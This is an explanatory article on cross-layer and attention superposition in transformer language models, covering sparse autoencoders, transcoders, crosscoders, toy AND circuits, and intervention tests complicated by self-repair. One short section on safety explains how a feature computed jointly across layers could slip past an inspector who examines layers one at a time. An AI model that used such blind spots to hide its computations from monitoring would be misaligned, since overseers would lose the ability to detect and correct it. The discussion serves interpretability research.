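# Superposition spread across layers and attention heads

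## What does it mean for a feature or circuit to be spread across layers or heads?

A neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, because the internal patterns that represent those properties can overlap. Researchers call this superposition and have mostly studied it within single layers. Cross-layer superposition is the hypothesis that several layers compute the same property jointly and in parallel, with no single layer doing the whole computation. Attention superposition is the same hypothesis about attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Both ideas come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the steps a network takes from its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Researchers in this field usually explain a behaviour by finding a circuit,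 a small set of connected components that together produce it.

### The transformer as a running sum

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form suited to studying circuits. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, the attention heads first add their outputs, giving x′ = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + …, and the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adds its own, giving x′ + MLP(x′). The MLP contains the layer's neurons. A linear map takes the stream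 to a long list of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second linear map takes the result back to the stream.

The residual stream only adds up what layers write to it. What one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes its negative, so layer 20 can read what layer 3 wrote without help from the layers between. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

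An attention layer has several heads that run independently, and each adds its own result to the residual stream. A head has two separable parts. The query-key part (QK) compares the current token with itself and each earlier token to set how much the head attends to each. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head takes from the tokens it attends to and how it writes that to the current position. The head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the stream at position i, where QK supplies the attention weights Aᵢⱼ and OV is the matrix product W_O W_V.

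The division between QK and OV limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues found that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because QK matches "keep" to the preposition, OV matches "keep" to the final word, and no part of the head processes all three words together. They often saw such errors in one-layer models.

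### Features that overlap

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) model a feature as a direction in activation space, though they say they have no single definition of the term that they are confident in. If features are directions, a layer's state is a weighted sum of them, and each weight is the strength of that feature.

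Take a layer with two neurons and three features: "the text is in French", "the sentence is a question" and "the text is computer code". Three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, but they can be 120° apart, say (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so that the dot product between any two is −0.5. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. When only the French feature is active, the neurons hold (1, 0). Taking the dot product with each of the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.

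The readout is less accurate when two features are active at once. A French question puts the neurons at (0.5, 0.87), and the readout gives 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. When all three features are active, the neurons hold (0, 0), the same as when none are, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and two are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues found this same triangle, in which each feature occupies two thirds of a dimension, in small networks trained on sparse synthetic features. They also found pentagons, tetrahedra and pairs of opposite directions.

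Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated features. Real models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored along perpendicular directions, both rotated 45° away from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this result with a toy case that has four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a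 single on-off neuron. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two.

### Dictionaries and how to score them

If neurons are the wrong units, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may find better ones. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually far more than the layer has neurons, and reconstructs one layer's activations from a few of them at a time. It approximates an activation vector x as b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input (zero for most features) and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a 512-neuron MLP.

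An SAE describes what a layer holds at one point, but not how the layer computed it. To study the computation, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which are wide, sparse replacements for an MLP that take the MLP's input and predict its output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the residual stream. The direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer is the first feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the second feature's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights and is the same for every input, so researchers can trace connections between layers without redoing the analysis for each sentence.

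Researchers judge both kinds of dictionary by reconstruction error and L0. Reconstruction error measures how far the dictionary's output is from the vector it should reproduce. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. A dictionary can nearly always reduce its error by activating more features, so comparing the errors of two dictionaries means little unless their L0 is equal.

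Even in a fair comparison, either transcoders or SAEs can come out ahead. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and in a blind test they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. Shi and colleagues cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, whose developers found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of one model.

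Neither number measures whether a dictionary has found the units that the network uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of an MLP and trained one linear map to correct the result. This crude substitute had a much higher reconstruction error than transcoders, yet it preserved the model's predictions better. They also found that the strongest activations of single neurons are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but that neurons do worse when weaker activations are included. How polysemantic a neuron appears therefore depends partly on which of its activations one examines. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder activity came from features that closely match a single neuron.

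### One feature, two layers, five explanations

SAEs and ordinary transcoders work on one layer at a time, which causes problems when a feature appears in several layers. Suppose a model has a "French question" feature that is active when a sentence is both French and a question. A researcher finds it in the residual stream after layer 5 and again after layer 6. At least five mechanisms could explain why it appears in both places. The strengths in the table are invented for illustration, and 1 is the full strength that later layers need.

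| Mechanism | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 reads | Layer 6 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | "French question", 1 | nothing relevant | nothing relevant |
| Amplification | "French question", 0.4 | "French question" | "French question", 0.6 |
| Redundancy | "French question", 1 | "French" and "question" | "French question", 1 |
| Multi-step circuit | "question", 1 | "French" and "question" | "French question", 1 |
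| Cross-layer superposition | "French question", 0.4 | "French" and "question" | "French question", 0.6 |

A feature can persist across layers simply because nothing removes it from the residual stream's running sum. This persistence can greatly inflate the feature count in a layer-by-layer description. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, imagine two features that combine to form a third, and all three then stay in the stream. Separate SAEs at each layer would list 13 features where there are three. That duplication is one reason they proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers several layers at once.

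Under amplification, layer 5 alone detects the feature, and layer 6 strengthens it. In both this row and the last one, the feature stands at 0.4 after layer 5 and at 1 after layer 6, so no record of its strength at each depth, however precise, can distinguish the two cases. Layer 6 responds to the partial feature from layer 5 under amplification, but to the same inputs that layer 5 used in the last row. Many of the features that Lindsey and colleagues found build up gradually over several layers, which fits cross-layer superposition, but they concede that amplification would look the same. Only an intervention, such as removing layer 5's contribution and observing layer 6, can tell the two apart.

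Redundancy means that either layer alone would be enough. In the table both write at full strength, but a backup can also write nothing while the other component is active. Elhage and colleagues mention in passing in their 2021 framework that a head may show zero weight for a role because another head attends to the same token and already performs that role.

In a multi-step circuit, a later layer needs an earlier layer's result to compute a new feature. For example, layer 5 detects that a sentence is a question, and layer 6 combines this with "French", which was already in the residual stream, to compute "French question". A researcher could find "French question" after layer 5, before any component has computed it, because a readout that adds the strengths of "French" and "question" and fires only when the total passes 1.5 will pick out French questions.

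The best-known real example is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the first layer, a head copies into each position the identity of the previous token, so in "Mrs Dursley" the position of "Dursley" also carries the information "preceded by Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the position that carries this information and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The circuit spans two layers, but each layer performs its own step, and an analyst can say where each step happens.

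In cross-layer superposition, both layers start from the same inputs and each supplies part of the answer, rather than handling separate steps. Lindsey and colleagues call two neighbouring layers "almost parallel branches". The neurons that supply the 0.4 and the 0.6 also contribute to many other features, which is why this is called superposition. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) presents the idea as the natural next step in a search for features that began with single neurons and moved on to groups of neurons within a layer. It adds that a model can match one with twice as many neurons this way only if the number of features that span layers grows faster than in proportion to the number of neurons.

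Usage of the term varies. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses cross-layer superposition to mean that a few features, active at the same time in different layers, together encode one concept. That definition concerns what the layers represent, while the one in the table concerns what they compute. In every row of the table, the finished feature is in the residual stream at full strength after layer 6, so an SAE trained at that point could in principle find it. This is true even in the last row, where the computation that produces the feature is spread over more than one place. Theory offers little guidance on how much a network could gain this way, because the known limits on how many features fit into a given width apply to one site in the network. Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features distributed over several layers.

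A real network may not fit a single row. For example, layer 6 could respond partly to the ingredients and partly to layer 5's unfinished result, which would combine the second row and the last.

Fewer of these mechanisms are possible for heads in the same attention layer, because they all read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. One head therefore cannot amplify another's output or build a further step on it. Two heads that contribute to the same behaviour are either redundant or each implement part of it. These behaviours are attentional features, which are rules for which tokens to attend between and what information to move. In attention superposition, several heads would jointly implement each rule, and every head would take part in several rules. All five mechanisms are possible for heads in different layers, as they are for MLPs.

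### Why it matters for safety

One hope for this research is that people could inspect an AI system's internal workings for signs of danger. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition. But being able to read each layer separately doesn't guarantee that an inspector will find everything, because a computation can be spread across layers. Under cross-layer superposition, an inspector who examines only the output of layer 5's MLP finds a weak contribution mixed in with those of other features, and could reasonably dismiss it as noise, then do the same at layer 6. The finished feature might be visible in the residual stream after layer 6, but that wouldn't show how the network computed it. Similarly, a training rule that requires every MLP to keep most of its neurons inactive limits the activity within each layer but doesn't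 prevent a computation from being divided between layers.

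## How could several layers compute one feature together, and what would show it?

Layers 5 and 6 can share the computation of "French question" because consecutive layers of a transformer work almost in parallel.

### Two layers as one wide layer

Take two consecutive MLPs and leave attention aside. If x is the stream before the first MLP, the stream after the second is

x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x + MLP₁(x)).

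The second MLP receives x plus the first MLP's output. If its neurons' input weights are perpendicular to everything the first MLP writes, they don't respond to that output, and the sum is x + MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x). A single MLP with both sets of neurons would give exactly the same result. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point by redrawing the network as a graph, where two layers are parallel branches except for one extra connection through which the earlier layer can affect the later one.

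Unlike a two-step circuit, a one-step circuit doesn't need that connection. If a model has dozens of layers and a feature takes one step to compute, the architecture doesn't require all the neurons for that step to be in the same layer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that splitting may be quite natural when a model has more layers than the circuit has steps. But later layers can't use the feature at full strength until every layer computing it has added its share, so a 15-step circuit in a 20-layer model has little room to split its steps.

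*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves that, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Storing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons. A network may therefore run short of neurons for computing features long before it runs out of room to store the results, and it might spread the computation across several layers to ease that shortage.

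Evidence from a real model suggests that the extra connection often matters little. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model, and usually only a few later layers changed their contributions to the prediction. They also cite earlier work on image classifiers with residual connections, where layers often did not depend on one another. Cross-layer superposition needs this independence, but layers with unrelated functions would also have it.

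### Half a million ANDs in four layers

The clearest example of cross-layer superposition is an artificial network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, only a few are 1 at any time, and the AND of two inputs is 1 only when both are. If one input represents "French" and another represents "question", their AND represents "French question".

The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of inputs is to give each pair (a, b) its own neuron, which computes ReLU(a + b − 1). With 1,024 inputs, this takes 523,776 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a single layer that needs far fewer. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of the inputs it reads are on. One neuron's output isn't enough to identify which two, but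 many neurons read both a and b, each along with a different selection of other inputs. When a and b are both on, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, only some of them fire, because of other inputs that happen to be on. The average over these neurons therefore approximates the AND of a and b, and Hänni and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width.

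As an invented example, suppose the layer has 1,024 neurons and each reads any given input with probability 1/4, so that about 64 neurons read both members of any pair. (Hänni and colleagues set this probability to (log m)²/√d for m inputs and d neurons. Their proofs concern the limit of very large networks, and here the formula gives about 1.5, which is too large to be a probability.) Suppose inputs a, b and c are on and all others are off.

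- For the pair (a, b), each of the 64 neurons outputs 1, or 2 if it also reads c. The average is about 1.25.
- For a pair made of a and some input that is off, each neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of b and c it reads. The average is about 0.5.
- For a pair with both inputs off, the average is lower still, at about 0.17.

A cutoff at 0.875, halfway between 0.5 and 1.25, picks out the three true pairs almost without error.

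Interpretability researchers have proposed a way to spread this computation over several layers. They divide the residual stream into one part for inputs and one for outputs, and assign each neuron to a layer at random. Every neuron reads only from the input part and writes only to the output part, so no MLP's output affects another MLP. Four layers of 256 neurons then compute exactly what one layer of 1,024 neurons would. If each neuron writes to its own dimension, the 1,024 dimensions hold all 523,776 ANDs as overlapping directions. No single layer computes the AND of a and b, and reading it accurately from the neurons requires averaging over all four layers.

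If the 64 neurons for a pair are spread evenly, each layer has 16 of them and carries a quarter of the signal. The noise comes from the other active inputs that each neuron reads. If this interference is independent from neuron to neuron, it grows with the square root of their number, so 16 neurons carry half as much noise as 64. The noise relative to the signal is therefore twice as high in one layer as across all 64 neurons. With three inputs on, 3,063 pairs have exactly one active member, and each has a one or two per cent chance that its average over 16 neurons passes the cutoff, so reading a single layer this way would turn up dozens of false pairs along with the three true ones.

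After the second layer, the ANDs would be at about half their final strength, with about 1.4 times the final relative noise. An SAE trained on the stream at that point could easily recover the inputs, which are fully represented in their own part of the stream. In the output part, it might learn weak versions of some ANDs, particularly those with most of their neurons in the first two layers, or it might leave much of the activity as reconstruction error.

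A real transformer would not match the construction exactly, because it rescales the stream before each layer, usually with an operation called LayerNorm that divides by a factor proportional to the stream's size. As outputs accumulate, that factor grows and the inputs reach later layers at a smaller scale, so the outputs have some effect even on neurons that don't read from the output part.

### Would training produce such a network?

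Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable without training. Scattered neurons with random input weights would therefore carry some of each AND from the start, and training would only need to strengthen the useful ones.

If random neurons make every AND readable, an analyst can combine neurons from several layers and read off a feature that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues raise this problem for single layers, and advise caution about how many SAE features a model actually uses. The same caution applies at least as much to a readout that can draw on neurons from four layers. Such a readout would show that the layers jointly carry the information, but not that they jointly compute a feature for later use.

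Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the task to see what they would learn. Most runs had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and one layer of 1,000 neurons followed by a linear readout. Training found a different circuit from that of Hänni and colleagues, in which every neuron contributes to every AND. Each neuron gives each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 (three quarters of the time) or about −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups:

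| Group | Weights on a and b | Both off | Only a on | Only b on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These outputs assume a bias of 0.05 and ignore the other inputs. The readout combines the group averages as 4(A + C − B1 − B2), which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

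Training spread every AND over the whole layer even when there were as many neurons as pairs, enough for each AND to have its own. If the neurons had sat in several layers that all read the same inputs, the same arithmetic would have favoured using all of them. Newgas did not test this, because he trained only one layer of neurons, and a second layer could also have built on the first. The circuit also depends on sparsity. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on at once, training began to find cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together. Newgas also gave extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs of a pair are on, since otherwise a network can do well by always outputting 0.

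Theory predicts that deeper networks will correct errors between layers, which could easily be mistaken for cross-layer superposition. When one set of ANDs feeds into another, the errors grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This layer reads a noisy version of a feature and writes a cleaner one, much as an amplifying layer reads a weak version and writes a stronger one. If real networks do this, many of their features will take shape over two or more layers even though a single layer computed each one. How far the theory applies to real networks is an open question. It covers only sparse features that are either on or off, and Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

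### Silencing a layer and blocking a path

To tell the five mechanisms apart, an analyst can remove layer 5's contribution for every later layer, including layer 6, or block only the path from layer 5 to layer 6. In the second case, layer 6 runs as if layer 5 had written nothing relevant, but later layers still receive layer 5's output.

The table below shows the predicted strength of the "French question" feature after layer 6 under each mechanism, using the invented strengths from the previous section. Redundancy has one row for each kind of backup.

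| Mechanism | No intervention | Layer 5 silenced | Path from 5 to 6 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplification | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Redundancy, both layers write | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Redundancy, layer 6 is a silent backup | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Multi-step circuit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-layer superposition | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Researchers proposed the path-blocking test after a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features help predict the MLP outputs of several layers, merged two known steps of a small handmade network into one. They reasoned that blocking the path should break a multi-step circuit but leave cross-layer superposition intact. The table supports this, but it also shows that the block leaves persistence and one form of redundancy intact. Only blocking and silencing together identify cross-layer superposition, where silencing layer 5 should remove part of the feature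 and blocking the path should remove none of it.

The four-layer AND network behaves this way. Silencing one layer removes about a quarter of each AND, and silencing two removes about half. Blocking every path between the layers changes nothing, because the neurons never read from the output part of the stream. If two layers are redundant, silencing either one leaves enough of the feature, but silencing both removes it entirely.

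The block takes three runs of the model. The analyst first runs the model on a French question and on a control sentence, such as an English statement, and stores layer 5's output each time. In the third run, the model processes the French question again, but layer 6 receives layer 5's output from the control sentence. The swap must cover layer 6's attention heads as well as its MLP, because the heads also receive layer 5's output and could pass it on. Later layers receive layer 5's output from the French question and layer 6's new output.

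Choosing how much of layer 5's output to swap is harder. If the analyst swaps only the part along the "French question" direction, the swap may miss the "question" signal that layer 5 writes in the multi-step circuit. Layer 6 would then work normally, and the analyst would mistake the circuit for cross-layer superposition. Swapping the whole output avoids that mistake but risks the opposite one. Layer 6 may need something unrelated from layer 5, such as a marker for the start of the sentence, and fail without it even though the two layers share the work on "French question". So if layer 6 still works normally after the full swap, that is stronger evidence for cross-layer superposition than a failure would be against it.

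The analyst also has to measure the feature itself, because the model's final answer can mislead. Suppose a later layer reacts to "French question" only when its strength is above 0.8. Under cross-layer superposition, silencing layer 5 leaves a strength of 0.6, so the behaviour disappears completely, as it would in a multi-step circuit. Measuring the feature's strength avoids this problem, but the analyst needs to know which direction to measure.

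### Later layers compensate for the damage

The predictions in the table assume that the rest of the network behaves as before. Language models often compensate instead, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the effect on the logit of the model's top answer. The logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

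They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit, with its total effect, which is how far the logit changes when the layer is removed and every later layer reacts. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

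Compensation on that scale would make the silencing column of the table hard to use. If later layers restored 70% of whatever "French question" lost, the feature would end at 0.7 instead of 0 in a multi-step circuit, and at 0.88 instead of 0.6 under cross-layer superposition. An analyst who measured 0.7 in the multi-step case would wrongly pick cross-layer superposition. The 70% figure comes from whole attention layers and the score of an answer, so it can't be assumed to hold for a single feature in an MLP, but an effect half that size would still make the rows hard to tell apart.

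Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head, so an analyst can't correct for self-repair with a fixed percentage.

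Some of the repair involves no backup computation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The size of the effect depends on how the output is removed. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it mattered most, replacing its output with zeros reduced the LayerNorm divisor every time, while replacing it with the output from another text did so on 91% of tokens. They recommend avoiding zeros, holding the divisor fixed, or intervening on single paths instead of whole components.

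Measuring the feature immediately after layer 6 also helps, because later layers cannot affect the measurement. Only layer 6 can then compensate for the loss of layer 5, and the analyst can check for that by comparing what layer 6 writes with and without layer 5. Under cross-layer superposition, layer 6 writes 0.6 both times, whereas a silent backup writes 0 with layer 5 and 1 without it.

Layer 6 might instead supply whatever is missing. It would compute "French question" from "French" and "question", compare the result with the 0.4 already in the stream, and write the remaining 0.6. With no intervention, this looks exactly like cross-layer superposition. If the analyst removes layer 5's output, layer 6 writes the full 1 and the total stays the same. If the analyst blocks the path from layer 5 to layer 6, layer 6 again writes 1, and the total rises to 1.4. Layers that top up a feature in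 this way would share the work on normal inputs, but each could compute the whole feature alone.

Rushing and Nanda describe a more general version of this idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer acts to reduce its error. They found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when they add extra copies of its own output to the stream it reads, as a head that tops up would. They also cite backup heads for copying a name from earlier in a sentence, which do little while earlier heads are copying the name but start copying it when given the stream that the earlier heads read. However, they report informally that the heads in induction circuits don't seem to have backups, and that circuits with several distinct steps fit the hypothesis poorly. All this evidence comes from attention heads and their effects on the next token,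 so it is unclear how often MLPs top up features.

### Comparing directions

A second proposed test needs no intervention. It compares the direction layer 5 writes with the direction of the feature layer 6 writes. The argument is that if the two are nearly perpendicular, layer 5 can't be supplying part of the same feature and must have computed a separate intermediate result, so the circuit has several steps. In the multi-step example, layer 5 writes "question" and layer 6 writes "French question", and the test gives the right answer if the model stores these in perpendicular directions.

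The four-layer AND network fails this test, although it has cross-layer superposition by construction. Each neuron writes to its own dimension, so the 16 neurons that one layer contributes to an AND share no dimensions with the 16 in any other layer, and the layers' contributions are exactly perpendicular. The test would therefore misclassify the network as a multi-step circuit, even though no layer reads another's output.

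Comparing each layer's output with the direction that later layers read works better in this case. Later layers would read the AND along a direction that covers all 64 dimensions. When only a and b are on, each layer's contribution to the AND has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), even though the contributions are perpendicular to each other. But this comparison can also fail, because a model may store related features in similar directions. If the direction for "French question" is close to the one for "question", then layer 5's output in the multi-step circuit also overlaps with what later layers read, and the circuit is mistaken for shared computation.

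A feature's direction can also drift with depth. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs pass many features on unchanged except for their direction. Layer 6 might read "French question" in one direction and write it in another, and comparing directions would then suggest that layer 6 had computed a new feature when it had only passed on an old one. It is safer to check which sentences activate each direction. A relayed copy of "French question" is active on the same sentences as the original, while a direction that stands for "question" is also active on English questions.

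## Do dictionaries trained on all layers at once find features that span layers?

Checking by hand which sentences activate each direction would take far too long for a whole model. A crosscoder matches directions across layers during training. It gives each dictionary entry one activation for all layers and a separate direction at each layer, so an entry can stay the same while its direction changes from layer to layer. Researchers often call these entries latents, to distinguish them from the features the model uses.

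### How a crosscoder works

For each token, a crosscoder takes the activation vectors a¹, a², … of all the layers it covers. Every layer has its own encoder matrix. The encoder multiplies each vector by its layer's matrix, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a ReLU:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Wˡ_enc aˡ + b_enc)

The vector f holds one number per latent, which is that latent's activation on the token. Every layer also has its own decoder, which reconstructs the layer's activations from the same f:

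âˡ = Wˡ_dec f + bˡ_dec

Column i of Wˡ_dec is the direction of latent i at layer l, and its length is the latent's decoder norm there. Suppose a "French question" latent has a decoder norm of 0.4 after layer 5 and 1 after layer 6. It contributes 0.4 and 1 to the two reconstructions when its activation is 1, and 0.2 and 0.5 when its activation is 0.5. The ratio between the two layers is the same for every input, so a single latent can't describe a feature that layer 5 computes in some sentences and layer 6 in others.

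The loss that Lindsey and colleagues minimise is

Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, which sums each latent's activation multiplied by the sum of its decoder norms.

That sum doesn't favor merging latents across layers. If "French question" has strength 1 at two layers, one shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two latents that cover one layer each also add 2 in total. A crosscoder gains from merging them only because it frees a place in the dictionary for something else. Lindsey and colleagues also considered the square root of the summed squares, under which the shared latent would add about 1.4 and the separate ones still 2. That version gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents across the whole model. They kept the plain sum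 because it allows a direct comparison with separate SAEs and is better at revealing features that belong to one layer.

### Which layers a latent may read

The basic version is acausal because every latent reads and reconstructs all the layers. A latent's activation at layer 3 can therefore depend on layer 15, which the model hasn't computed yet when layer 3 runs. This is acceptable for describing the model's activity but awkward for explaining how one step leads to the next.

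In the weakly causal crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues tested, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. A strictly causal crosscoder predicts only what the model computes after the point each latent reads. The cross-layer transcoder is strictly causal because it reads the residual stream before an MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and later ones. It can't capture what attention layers compute, because they bring in information from other tokens and each latent reads only one position.

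The weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal one to perform equally well. With the same training compute, it performed slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than separate SAEs, though a more efficient implementation might outperform the separate SAEs.

### One dictionary for 18 layers

In their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separately trained SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally, and they searched for the best number of latents for each compute budget.

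With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total. At large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

This loss penalizes a latent separately at every layer where its decoder norm is nonzero, so it measures how sparsely the dictionary describes individual layers. A different comparison counts each active crosscoder latent once for the whole model and adds up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. By that measure, the crosscoder had far fewer active latents at the same reconstruction error.

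Activations at different layers have a great deal in common, but this alone is weak evidence that layers share computation. A crosscoder would also have an advantage if features merely persisted from one layer to the next.

If features typically spanned only a few layers, a dictionary with latents limited to a few neighbouring layers should capture most of the benefit. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved roughly linearly, without levelling off. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute.

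### How latents change with depth

The decoder norms may explain why no window width was best. In a random sample of 50 latents, most had norms that peaked at one layer. Some norms dropped suddenly on either side of the peak, but many declined gradually, and many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers.

The gradual rise before a peak fits amplification and cross-layer superposition equally well. The decline after the peak may simply be due to the residual stream growing with depth, which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* confirms for several models. A feature that kept the same strength would make up a shrinking share of the stream. Because Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer before training, the feature's decoder norm would then fall even if no layer removed any of it.

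Latents' directions also change across layers, which researchers call feature drift. Most latents' directions were much more similar from layer to layer than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the latents' norms stayed high. Some latents hardly changed direction, while others were present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly.

Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the residual stream doesn't simply carry these features unchanged. To see what MLPs contribute, they trained another crosscoder that reads the stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those that appeared only in the input, only in the output, or in both. For latents in both, the input and output directions were only weakly similar on average. So a feature's decoder norms will be spread across many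 layers even when a single layer computes it, if MLPs in later layers relay it in new directions.

Some of the drift could also come from the crosscoder. A decoder only has to reproduce what a layer contains when the latent is active. If layer 8 adds a "reply in French" feature whenever a "French question" feature is active, one latent can cover both features, and its direction will change at layer 8 even though neither feature's direction has changed. These experiments don't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues describe all the experiments as preliminary, and they did not systematically check whether the latents were interpretable.

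### Other definitions of the same feature

A crosscoder treats features at two layers as the same if they are active on the same inputs. Earlier work was stricter, requiring a feature to have the same direction at every layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to the activations of all layers of BERT, an early 12-layer transformer. To see where each dictionary entry mattered, they averaged its 1,000 strongest activations at each layer. These averages rose or fell fairly smoothly over several layers.

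One entry came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At layer 0 it responded equally to all senses of the word, at layer 2 it favoured the verb, and at layer 4 it separated the two almost perfectly. A classifier that used only this entry's activation at layer 4 had an F1 score of 96.5%, slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model fine-tuned for the task. (The F1 score combines how many of the classifier's detections are right with how many true cases it finds.)

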